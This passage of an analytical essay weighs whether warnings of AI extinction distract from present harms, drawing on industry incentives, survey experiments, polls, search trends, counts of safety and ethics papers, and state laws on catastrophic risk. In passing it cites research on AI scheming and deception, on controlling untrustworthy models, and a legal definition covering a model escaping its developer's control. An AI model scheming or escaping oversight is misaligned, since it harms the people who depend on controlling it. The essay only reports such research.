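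This is strong evidence that nobody invented the fear as marketing. Some of the industry's fiercest critics agree. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, writes that the warnings are not just hype and that the people giving them believe what they say, but that this is no reason for the rest of us to believe them.

But a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still gain from talking about it. An umbrella seller who honestly expects rain will still sell more umbrellas by saying so. Lennard made her charge "regardless" of what the executives believe, so Amodei's opinions in 2013 aren't evidence against it. Alexander has refuted the claim that the companies are lying and then treated the claim that they benefit as refuted too.

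People can also gain from talk of extinction that they sincerely believe. Those who think AI will be immensely powerful are more likely to start AI companies than those who think it will be moderately useful, and they may be better at raising billions from investors. Eventually, the heads of the biggest companies would sincerely believe that AI could transform or destroy the world, partly because people without that belief had gone into other work. An executive who fears extinction may also conclude, without noticing any bias, that the safest policy is the one that keeps her own company ahead.

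An older argument holds that the executives cannot mean what they say about extinction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the industry leaders who signed that year's statement thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill us all, they should have shut down their data centres at once. The obvious reply, familiar from the quarrel over SURA, is that a company that stops alone lets a less careful one take the lead. A sincere person could carry on for that reason, though it is also a very convenient belief for the head of an AI company.

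If the warnings work as advertising, they should make investors or customers keener. In September they seem to have done the reverse, at least briefly, since Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that two months later Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest public offering of shares ever. The warnings plainly hadn't frightened investors away, but investors also had Anthropic's products to consider, so we can't tell whether the warnings attracted any of them. The day before the offering, the Center for AI Safety released a public statement about Anthropic's risk-taking, which now has over 1,000 signatories. We wouldn't expect that if the safety community were advertising for Anthropic.

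Talk of extinction also looks like a risky diversion for an AI company. A company that wanted people to forget about copyright would do better to choose a subject that didn't make them want to shut it down. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentions efforts by legislators to suspend AI progress until there is federal oversight, and by November AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control. The talk could still be a diversion, especially if the company expects the frightening proposals to fail and the modest ones to disappear unnoticed.

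Companies' private lobbying is better evidence of regulatory capture than their public statements. According to an essay quoted in the blog post *AIs and alignment with human values*, OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation while publicly calling for more government involvement. That is hypocritical, but it doesn't fit the usual capture story, in which a big company wants heavy rules because its rivals can't afford them. It looks more like the behavior of a company that dislikes regulation and wants to seem responsible. The same essay warns that established companies that help design the law are well placed to capture it. Checking for that would require comparing the drafts they proposed with the law that passed.

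### Who pays for the backlash?

Companies can gain from the distraction argument too. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out "proximate challenges". Meta was giving away the weights of its models at the time, so strict rules on powerful models would have been awkward for it. Buolamwini, who had no such interest, had made much the same argument the month before.

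Since Coxon's resignation, some of the hostility to the AI safety community has come from people with money at stake. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising the testing organisation METR. All nine had been around for a long time, but each became much more common immediately after the resignation.

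Many of the most active accounts belonged to an overlapping network with ties to the AI industry, the White House and political operatives. They included the industry-linked advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of that advocacy. The White House joined in by reposting a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism".

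Johnston clearly sympathises with the people under attack, but he concedes that groups that warn about AI also have plenty of money and deserve scepticism for it, and that some of the most active critics have no known ties to the industry. One of them, Jim Stewartson, is on the left and dismisses fears about safety as industry hype.

His method can show that people with industry ties posted a lot, but not how much of the backlash depends on them. He searched for accounts pushing a particular set of attacks, so he would have missed critics who made other arguments or wrote in magazines. The jump in September doesn't prove coordination, because thousands of people who had never met would have started posting about Coxon that week anyway. A tie to an investment firm also doesn't prove that someone was paid to post.

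Even so, it is hard to say what "the AI industry" wants, because its members have pushed in different directions. Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slower pace while Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI, paid for advocacy against regulation. That spending suggests the firm does not think talk of extinction helps the industry as a whole.

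## Does hearing about extinction make people care less about present harms?

Reading that AI may kill everyone could make someone worry less about biased hiring software, worry more, or worry just as much as before. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people to see which happens (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

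### The Zurich experiments

Three of the four groups of participants read five headlines about AI, along with the opening text of each article. One group's headlines presented AI as a catastrophic danger, another's were about its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

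The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a hypothesis after seeing the results and claim they had planned to test it.

In February, participants rated the likelihood that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be. In May they instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

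The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating. A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. With 69 hypotheses, three or four would pass that test by luck alone, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values upwards.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
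|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing a catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
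| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harms also rose, though only the rise in February was clearly more than chance. If fear of catastrophe had used up people's capacity to worry, those ratings should have fallen.

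The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly misses the usual threshold. Critics would expect this result most, because a biased hiring program may well seem less important to someone who has just read about the end of the world.

When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June with more people, the rating rose slightly. The P value before adjustment was 0.45, so the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A fall as large as May's is therefore unlikely among the June participants, but a small one is possible. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. The results may also differ for reasons other than chance, since half the May participants were British, and everyone in the May study rated only one statement about immediate harms instead of several.

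Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair conclusion and a little weaker than their title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

In June, people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe, and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The equal ratings are odd if taken literally, because extinction would be worse than harms such as job loss. Some participants may have used the scale to express general unease about AI.

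### The limits of the experiments

The three questions were about what AI might do, not how much participants cared. Someone can rate biased software as likely and significant and never think about it again. A rating scale also lets people rate every risk highly, whereas voters and donors have to choose between them. Participants in the first two studies also ranked the risks, but the published case that extinction talk doesn't distract people rests mainly on the ratings.

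The participants read for a few minutes and answered straight away. Months of coverage might have a much bigger effect, or people might get used to it. By February 2024, all the participants, including the group that read no headlines, had also lived through a year of news about extinction. If that news had already made people care less about bias, it would have affected all four groups equally, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

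Newspapers also have limited space. If an editor replaces an article about fraud with one about extinction, readers lose whatever they would have learned about fraud. The experiments mainly compared people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing, so they tested whether worrying about one thing makes readers worry less about another. Comparing the catastrophe group with the group that read about immediate harms would come closer to testing the effect of replacing one article with the other.

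When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguishes between distracting individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, and distracting the coalitions that influence policy. He doubts that talk of extinction has distracted those coalitions either, but a survey of the public can't show whether it has.

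### Messages that neither distract nor persuade

Perhaps warnings of extinction have too little effect on people to distract them from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have failed to mobilise the public. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They think the danger of extinction is real and want to know how to get voters to demand laws against it.

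In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each of six themes had three messages: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. To find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, they showed each participant four messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person did this 15 times, and so saw each message about three times.

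Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked them fourth out of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. For example, a parent can easily imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. These explanations are plausible, though the researchers acknowledge having no direct evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

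This kind of test can only compare messages with one another. Even if all four messages on the screen would make you sign a petition, you still have to call one the least compelling. A message's score therefore doesn't prove that it would or wouldn't mobilise people. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected losing a job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

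Each theme also had only three messages. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt "what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. Better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher.

Still, the tests help to explain how a message can fail both to distract people and to persuade them to act. It can persuade them only if it becomes important enough to compete with everything else in their lives, and it can distract them only if it takes their attention away from something else. Someone who reads that AI may kill everyone, thinks this is probably true and then moves on to something else has not given the warning enough attention for it to do either.

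Many voters seem to expect extinction without treating AI as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 American voters in late May and early June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% did both, or about 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% put AI in their top two, so expecting extinction made almost no difference to whether people treated AI as a priority.

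*What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study in which 403 Americans read short explanations of 16 worries about AI, including scams, job losses and superintelligence, and rated each one. They also rated their general concern about AI before and after reading, and it did not increase.

A longer and more vivid presentation can change people's minds. At the Harvard event on existential risk mentioned earlier, the audience heard a talk and a two-sided conversation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, and that 96% agreed afterwards that it should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Everyone in the audience had chosen to attend, and the paper reports only changes in views on existential risk, so we can't tell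 whether anyone left less worried about bias. But if an evening can change beliefs this much, five headlines may be too little exposure to show whether talk of extinction persuades or distracts people.

The surge of public interest in AI after Coxon's resignation also counts somewhat against Trippenbach and colleagues, since Coxon was talking about extinction. But he had given up a very well-paid job, and the heads of the companies then partly agreed with him, so people were responding to those events as well as to what he said.

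### What people searched for

In 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and considered himself closer to the safety community than to its critics, studied people's behavior rather than their answers to polls. He compared the months before and after that spring, when an open letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement brought extinction into the news.

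Grunewald counted Google searches for five AI ethics advocates, including Buolamwini and Gebru, five organisations, and four subjects: algorithmic bias, AI ethics, autonomous weapons and copyright. After the wave of warnings, most of these searches were about as common as before, or more common. The advocates also kept gaining followers on X, apparently faster than before.

ChatGPT had made people more interested in almost everything to do with AI, so these increases prove little by themselves. Grunewald therefore built a simple statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from the effect of interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14 search terms he found no clear effect. The other four were split:

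| Search term | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

All four effects are fairly small, measured in standard deviations (how much a quantity usually varies). The two clear gains were for a critic and a campaigning organisation, and the two clear losses were for topics. A public quarrel about extinction might make critics better known without getting more people to read about the problems they study. But four results are too few to establish this, and the estimate for searches about algorithmic bias was slightly positive.

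Grunewald called the evidence weak. His model works only if nothing else affected both interest in extinction and interest in the other subjects, and he thought something probably had. For example, a lawsuit against an AI company could lead people to look up copyright in a week when extinction was out of the news. Follower counts are an even rougher measure, because some followers may have come to watch the argument. He also examined laws and grants, and concluded that the evidence as a whole gave some reason to doubt that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from present harms.

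Trippenbach and colleagues tracked a few search terms worldwide up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement came out, but even then few people searched for it. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, though the warnings of 2023 had barely affected them.

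Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little that August, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to the suicide story. If they are right, news of a present harm led some people to look up extinction. Neither this small rise nor the low number of searches overall is strong evidence, since a frightened person is more likely to type "will AI kill us" than "AI extinction".

### Do the two worries rise together?

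Hearing about extinction could make people care more about present harms. For example, someone who learns that companies cannot fully control their models may become less willing to let a model judge job applications. The February experiment in Zurich fits this idea, since the catastrophe headlines also raised ratings of immediate harms, but the much weaker result in June suggests that any such effect is small.

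Polls can show whether the two worries exist side by side. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens about both between 31 March and 2 April. It asked how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and how concerned they were about AI "resulting in" a list of other problems:

| Wording | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| "The spread of misleading video and audio deep fakes" | 63% | 81% |
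| "The erosion of personal privacy" | 54% | 81% |
| "The replacement of human jobs" | 45% | 76% |
| "The exacerbation of mental health problems" | 43% | 72% |
| "The reinforcement of societal biases" | 37% | 65% |
| "the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% | 45% |

Bias worried people least among these present harms, but it still worried far more people than extinction did. Travis M. found a similar order among 16 worries, with misinformation first, discrimination tenth and superintelligence thirteenth, though most scores below the top three were close together.

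Many people must worry about both. If 45% are concerned about extinction and 81% about deepfakes, at least 26% are concerned about both, because the two figures add up to 126%. The overlap could be as high as 45%. YouGov would have to publish how the same individuals answered both questions to show whether people who worry about one are more likely to worry about the other.

Worry about extinction and worry about job loss both seem to have grown since 2024. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late-2024 survey in which 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 45% in a YouGov survey in spring 2026. In the earlier survey, 72% were not concerned about losing their own job or having their hours cut. In the later one, 55% of employed people were not concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut. The job figures are not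 strictly comparable, but only a large difference in method could produce such a change if worry had actually fallen.

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. The rise coincided with both the first wave of extinction warnings and the spread of ChatGPT, so nobody can say how much the warnings contributed. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare.

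Small changes in wording also matter. In late September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This doesn't show that concern rose from 45% to 73% since the spring, because far more things could potentially threaten our survival than will end the human race. People may also understand "concerned" differently, with some answering based on how terrible extinction would be and others on how likely they think it is.

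Comparing answers to the same question is safer. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. Both groups could read the same warnings, so something else, such as their opinion of the government or of the people who run AI companies, probably affected how they responded. A general distrust of the industry could make liberals more worried about both extinction and present harms, without either worry causing the other.

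Quinnipiac University also asked the same question about everyday life before and after the autumn's warnings. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported as a rise of 11 points in a year. In late September, when extinction was widely covered in the news, the figure was 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. Quinnipiac also asked in September which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

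People's worry about AI harming them personally neither clearly fell nor rose after the most intense month of extinction talk so far. That counts against the idea that such talk makes people forget about personal harm, and also against the idea that fear of extinction makes them warier of AI in general. The question about personal harm is broad, though, so the total could hide offsetting changes, such as less worry about biased software and more worry about jobs.

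## Has safety research displaced research on present harms?

If talk of extinction crowds anything out, research is a likely place to see it. A doctoral student who spends five years studying deceptive AI cannot spend those years studying bias in hiring software, whereas a voter can worry about both extinction and biased software.

### How far apart are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller, who found that safety and ethics researchers mostly work apart, began with 102,329 papers. They drew up lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept any paper that matched at least one keyword. In a trial on 225 papers, the safety list matched 41% of the papers that weren't about safety, and the ethics list matched 56% of those that weren't about ethics. They therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and remove papers whose main subject was neither, which left the 6,442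 they analysed.

They then scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety words counted as pure safety, one with only ethics words as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. They scored authors the same way, by pooling the scores of their papers.

Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Roytburg and Miller measure it as the share of co-author links that join people in the same field. As reported earlier, that share is 83.1%, excluding anyone with only one paper. If two groups of similar size mixed freely, it would be about half. To check their result against chance, they shuffled the field labels among the authors and, separately, rewired the links while keeping each author's number of links the same. Each method produced as much separation only very rarely.

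But shuffling can't correct for the keywords that co-authors share from the papers they wrote together. Because of these shared keywords, the method tends to put co-authors in the same field whether or not they prefer to work with people in their own field. An author with only safety keywords and an author with only ethics keywords could never have written a paper together, because its keywords would appear in both their records. In the network, 51% of authors had keywords from both lists. Labeling each author by the papers they wrote without the co-author in question would be fairer and would probably give a figure below 83%.

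The choice of keywords also matters. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about telling applicants why a bank's software rejected them could count as safety research.

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In their detailed results, which are about authors rather than papers, 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. The figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the field labels, so it is weak evidence that the link between these two fields is especially fragile. A few prolific people hold most scientific networks together, and they would connect almost any two groups within them.

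The gap between safety and ethics researchers looks real but moderate when measured by co-authorship links. Chains of at most five links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are not closely connected to one another either.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what papers discuss rather than who co-authored them. They collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety researchers and laboratories, and had a language model judge how far each paper engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as "disengaged". They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper on the inner workings of a neural network may leave out fairness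 simply because it is about something else. Only 32 papers, under 1%, were confrontational, so the quarrel common in opinion columns hardly appears in the research.

### Did ethics research shrink?

Two fields can ignore each other and both do well, so we need to count papers over time to see whether one has grown at the other's expense. Silva and Oduro (2026) do this in *Whose Safety?*, using 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three specialise in ethics.

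Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else. They defined safety narrowly, as work on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. They repeated the sorting on samples with another company's model. The two models' decisions about which papers to keep matched 98% of the time in the first pass and 85% of the time in the second.

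This table gives their counts for the first and last years, with percentages of all accepted papers:

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 38 times |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 3.8 times |
| All other papers | 6,594 (94.9%) | 17,665 (87.6%) | 2.7 times |
| Total | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |

Ethics research nearly quadrupled, growing faster than the conferences as a whole but far more slowly than safety research, which overtook it in 2025. Both fields gained share from the rest of machine learning.

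A critic could point instead to the seven machine learning and language conferences, where Silva and Oduro report that the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% by 2025. The share was probably about 3% in 2020, because the specialist conferences published over a third of that year's ethics papers, so it must have peaked between those years. Safety papers multiplied as the share fell, which is consistent with displacement, but the share would also have fallen if researchers had flooded the same conferences with papers on making language models more capable.

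Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) does its own keyword count each year at six of the conferences. According to its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), papers on fairness and bias roughly tripled between 2021 and 2025, from 150 to 462, as did papers on security and safety, from 215 to 641. In 2024, the year after the first wave of extinction warnings, papers on fairness and bias nearly doubled, from 212 to 408.

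Safety grew much faster in Silva and Oduro's count than in Stanford's, mainly because they defined it more narrowly. Stanford's category includes older kinds of security research, which were already common in 2021. Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers in both collections. The labels matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but for only 27% of those they called safety. Silva and Oduro classed most of the remaining safety papers as reliability or general machine learning. Whether safety has overtaken ethics therefore depends partly on how safety is defined.

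Stanford HAI also reports that responsible AI research as a whole has stayed at about 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019. There is little sign that safety papers are taking places from papers on bias, since fairness papers kept pace with safety papers in Stanford's count. But a new safety paper might displace one on bias if organisers or reviewers informally reserve a fixed share of places for responsible AI research.

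None of these counts can tell us how many ethics papers there would have been without the safety boom.

### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe?

Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with what safety researchers leave out. They draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the modern West treated the white, well-off man as if he represented all human beings. Wynter calls this "overrepresentation". In her account, the West cast Black and Indigenous people as subhuman and used this ranking to justify slavery and colonial rule.

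Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety makes the same move when it defines a catastrophe. They say the field treats a threat as a danger to humanity if it would reach wealthy white people, but calls harm to Black people "bias" and leaves it to another field. They note that most companies' safety frameworks have no trigger for racial discrimination. Before presenting their results, they also state which findings would contradict their argument, which theorists of this kind seldom do.

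Their results fit the theory. 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers study people, compared with about 10% of ethics papers, and audits of AI systems are about twelve times as common in ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. If safety researchers named Black communities as often as ethics researchers do, about 40 of those papers would name them.

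Some of this follows from the sorting rules. Silva and Oduro told the model to classify work on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. They also told it not to count catastrophic risk alone as harm to people, so a paper about preventing human extinction could be counted as mentioning no social harm. They are open about the first rule and don't base their argument on it.

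Silva and Oduro checked how the abstracts of the 254 papers that focus on race, in either field, described the racial harm. Only three used the language of safety. Several of the others had found that toxicity filters, or training meant to align a model, harmed speakers of African American English. A safety measure that harms people it is supposed to protect has a safety problem in any ordinary sense, so these papers are Silva and Oduro's best evidence that the field's boundary is in the wrong place.

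Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias "follows whose harm is at stake". A safety researcher could answer that extinction would kill Black people along with everyone else, and that it differs from other harms in the number of deaths and the impossibility of recovery. Silva and Oduro would ask who gets to decide what is catastrophic, since slavery and colonialism were catastrophes on almost any scale.

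We can't tell from the counts which of these explanations is right. If safety researchers regularly named other communities and left out Black ones, Wynter's explanation would be much stronger. But 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm, and the others mostly describe what a model does, such as producing harmful output. Wynter's readers may say that this is how one group passes for everyone, by never having to be named. A simpler explanation is that someone mapping the parts of a neural network has little reason to name anyone, and only 2% of interpretability papers mention harm to people.

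Research on Black communities is rare in ethics as well. Only 77 of the 4,226 ethics papers (1.8%) mention them. The number of papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, at about the same rate as the rest of ethics research. Researchers in this area have good reason to complain of neglect, but the neglect began before safety research grew rapidly.

### What did the new safety papers study?

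Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro examined. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, address risks that Silva and Oduro count as catastrophic. Fourteen of these are about scheming and deception, eleven about testing for dangerous capabilities, two about controlling models that may be untrustworthy, and one about biological risks.

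There is too little research on extinction for critics to say that it has taken over the conferences. People who fear extinction also have little reason to be reassured by the 38-fold increase in safety papers if most of those papers were about something else.

Twenty-eight is too low a count of the research inspired by fear of extinction. It omits 113 papers on scalable oversight (how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves), 37 on the theory of rational agents, and three on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Adding these brings the total to 181, or 8.3%. Many people who study interpretability also worry about an AI takeover, but nobody can tell from an abstract why its author chose the subject. The counts also leave out forums and company websites, where the AI safety community publishes much of its work.

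Still, the research closest to the community's origins has barely grown. Theory about rational agents, long a speciality of MIRI, went from about six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Work on attacking, testing and constraining models grew from about six papers to roughly 770 over the same period.

Much of that work should help people now. A chatbot that is harder to trick is harder to use for fraud, and companies that sell chatbots have their own reasons to want one. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) had already found a similar pattern in 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers published by November 2023. The largest group was about systems that fail when their data contain errors or unusual cases. The search terms included "robust", so the search was bound to find many such papers, but the researchers who wrote them also described their work as AI safety.

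Cost may explain some of the growth. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. One researcher gave up a study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant, because it would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. A difference that large would make research on models grow faster than research on the people they affect, even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

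### Bias research inside the companies

The best evidence of displacement comes from research published by AI companies. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies focused increasingly on alignment and testing, and less on bias in their models. Strauss and colleagues write that by the end of this period, only academic researchers were studying ethics and bias.

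They blame both commercial incentives and the philosophy of existential risk, which they call "x-risk ideology". They argue that under this philosophy the model itself is seen as the source of danger, which draws attention away from how people use it. This is plausible, since some of the companies had early ties to the safety community.

But the commercial explanation could account for the whole change. Alignment training makes a chatbot follow instructions, which customers will pay for, while a published study showing that the chatbot discriminates could become evidence in a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues did not try to separate the two causes. One test would be to compare companies whose leaders fear extinction with those whose leaders don't. If Meta, whose executives have mostly dismissed the danger, dropped its research on bias as quickly as Anthropic did, ideology would be a poor explanation.

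Other gaps also fit the commercial explanation better. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright, and found that they made up only 4% of the companies' research on generative AI. The share at universities was only 6%, even though universities don't sell chatbots. Academics may have neglected these subjects partly because companies don't share data on how people use their products.

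Some research on bias may also have continued under another name. According to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public writing, the company came to use "safety" to cover related concerns too. A team that tests whether a chatbot insults women could be relabelled from ethics to safety and keep doing the same work. Someone counting papers by label would then record a decline in ethics research, even though women were no less protected.

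### What would show displacement?

The most direct evidence would be researchers changing fields. One could count how many of the people who published on bias in 2021 were working on safety by 2025, and how many safety researchers had moved the other way. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracks moves between AI, computer systems and theory by labelling each computer scientist, year by year, with the subfield in which they published most, and recording a move whenever the label changed. Nobody seems to have done the same for ethics and safety, though Roytburg and Miller's collection already contains many authors with papers in both.

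Even this would miss people who never started research on present harms. A student who would have studied surveillance in 2019 may go straight into red-teaming in 2025, and would have no earlier papers to compare. To find such students, someone would have to ask applicants to doctoral programmes what they had considered and why they chose as they did. Some answers might resemble one from Bo and colleagues' interviews, in which a student interested in AI's effects on society described an adviser who "just wants to improve on the benchmarks and achieve AGI". In that laboratory, the student's interests competed with work on making AI more capable, not with work on extinction risk.

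Reviewers could also displace ethics research by rejecting more of it. Both of the large counts cover only accepted papers, so they can't show whether researchers submitted fewer ethics papers or reviewers rejected more. ICLR, a major machine learning conference, publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. A researcher could compare the acceptance rates of papers on bias with those of other papers with similar scores, before and after 2023. If reviewers had started to favour safety, papers on bias should have needed higher scores to be accepted.

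A sudden change in funding for safety research would be the best test of cause and effect, because it changes how much of that research people can do without directly changing their interest in bias. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX in November 2022 caused such a change by wiping out grants that safety researchers had been counting on. If safety had been drawing people away from ethics, the universities that lost most of this money should have produced relatively more ethics research over the next few years. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and nearly everyone in the field changed their plans, which makes the effect of the lost grants hard to isolate.

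## Have law and funding turned away from present harms?

Silva and Oduro also write that AI safety has used "political and monetary influence" to move governments' attention away from harms that already affect the public. Between September 2025 and July 2026, three American states passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI, while Colorado repealed a pioneering law against discrimination by AI before it took effect and the European Union postponed its rules on software that screens job applicants. These events seem to fit the claim, but legislators had other reasons for the repeal and the postponement, and some new laws did address present harms.

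### Three state laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share much of their wording. All three cover "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. This definition covers human extinction as well as incidents with only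 as many casualties as a bad train crash.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their findings. They also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

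The main differences are in timing and checking:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
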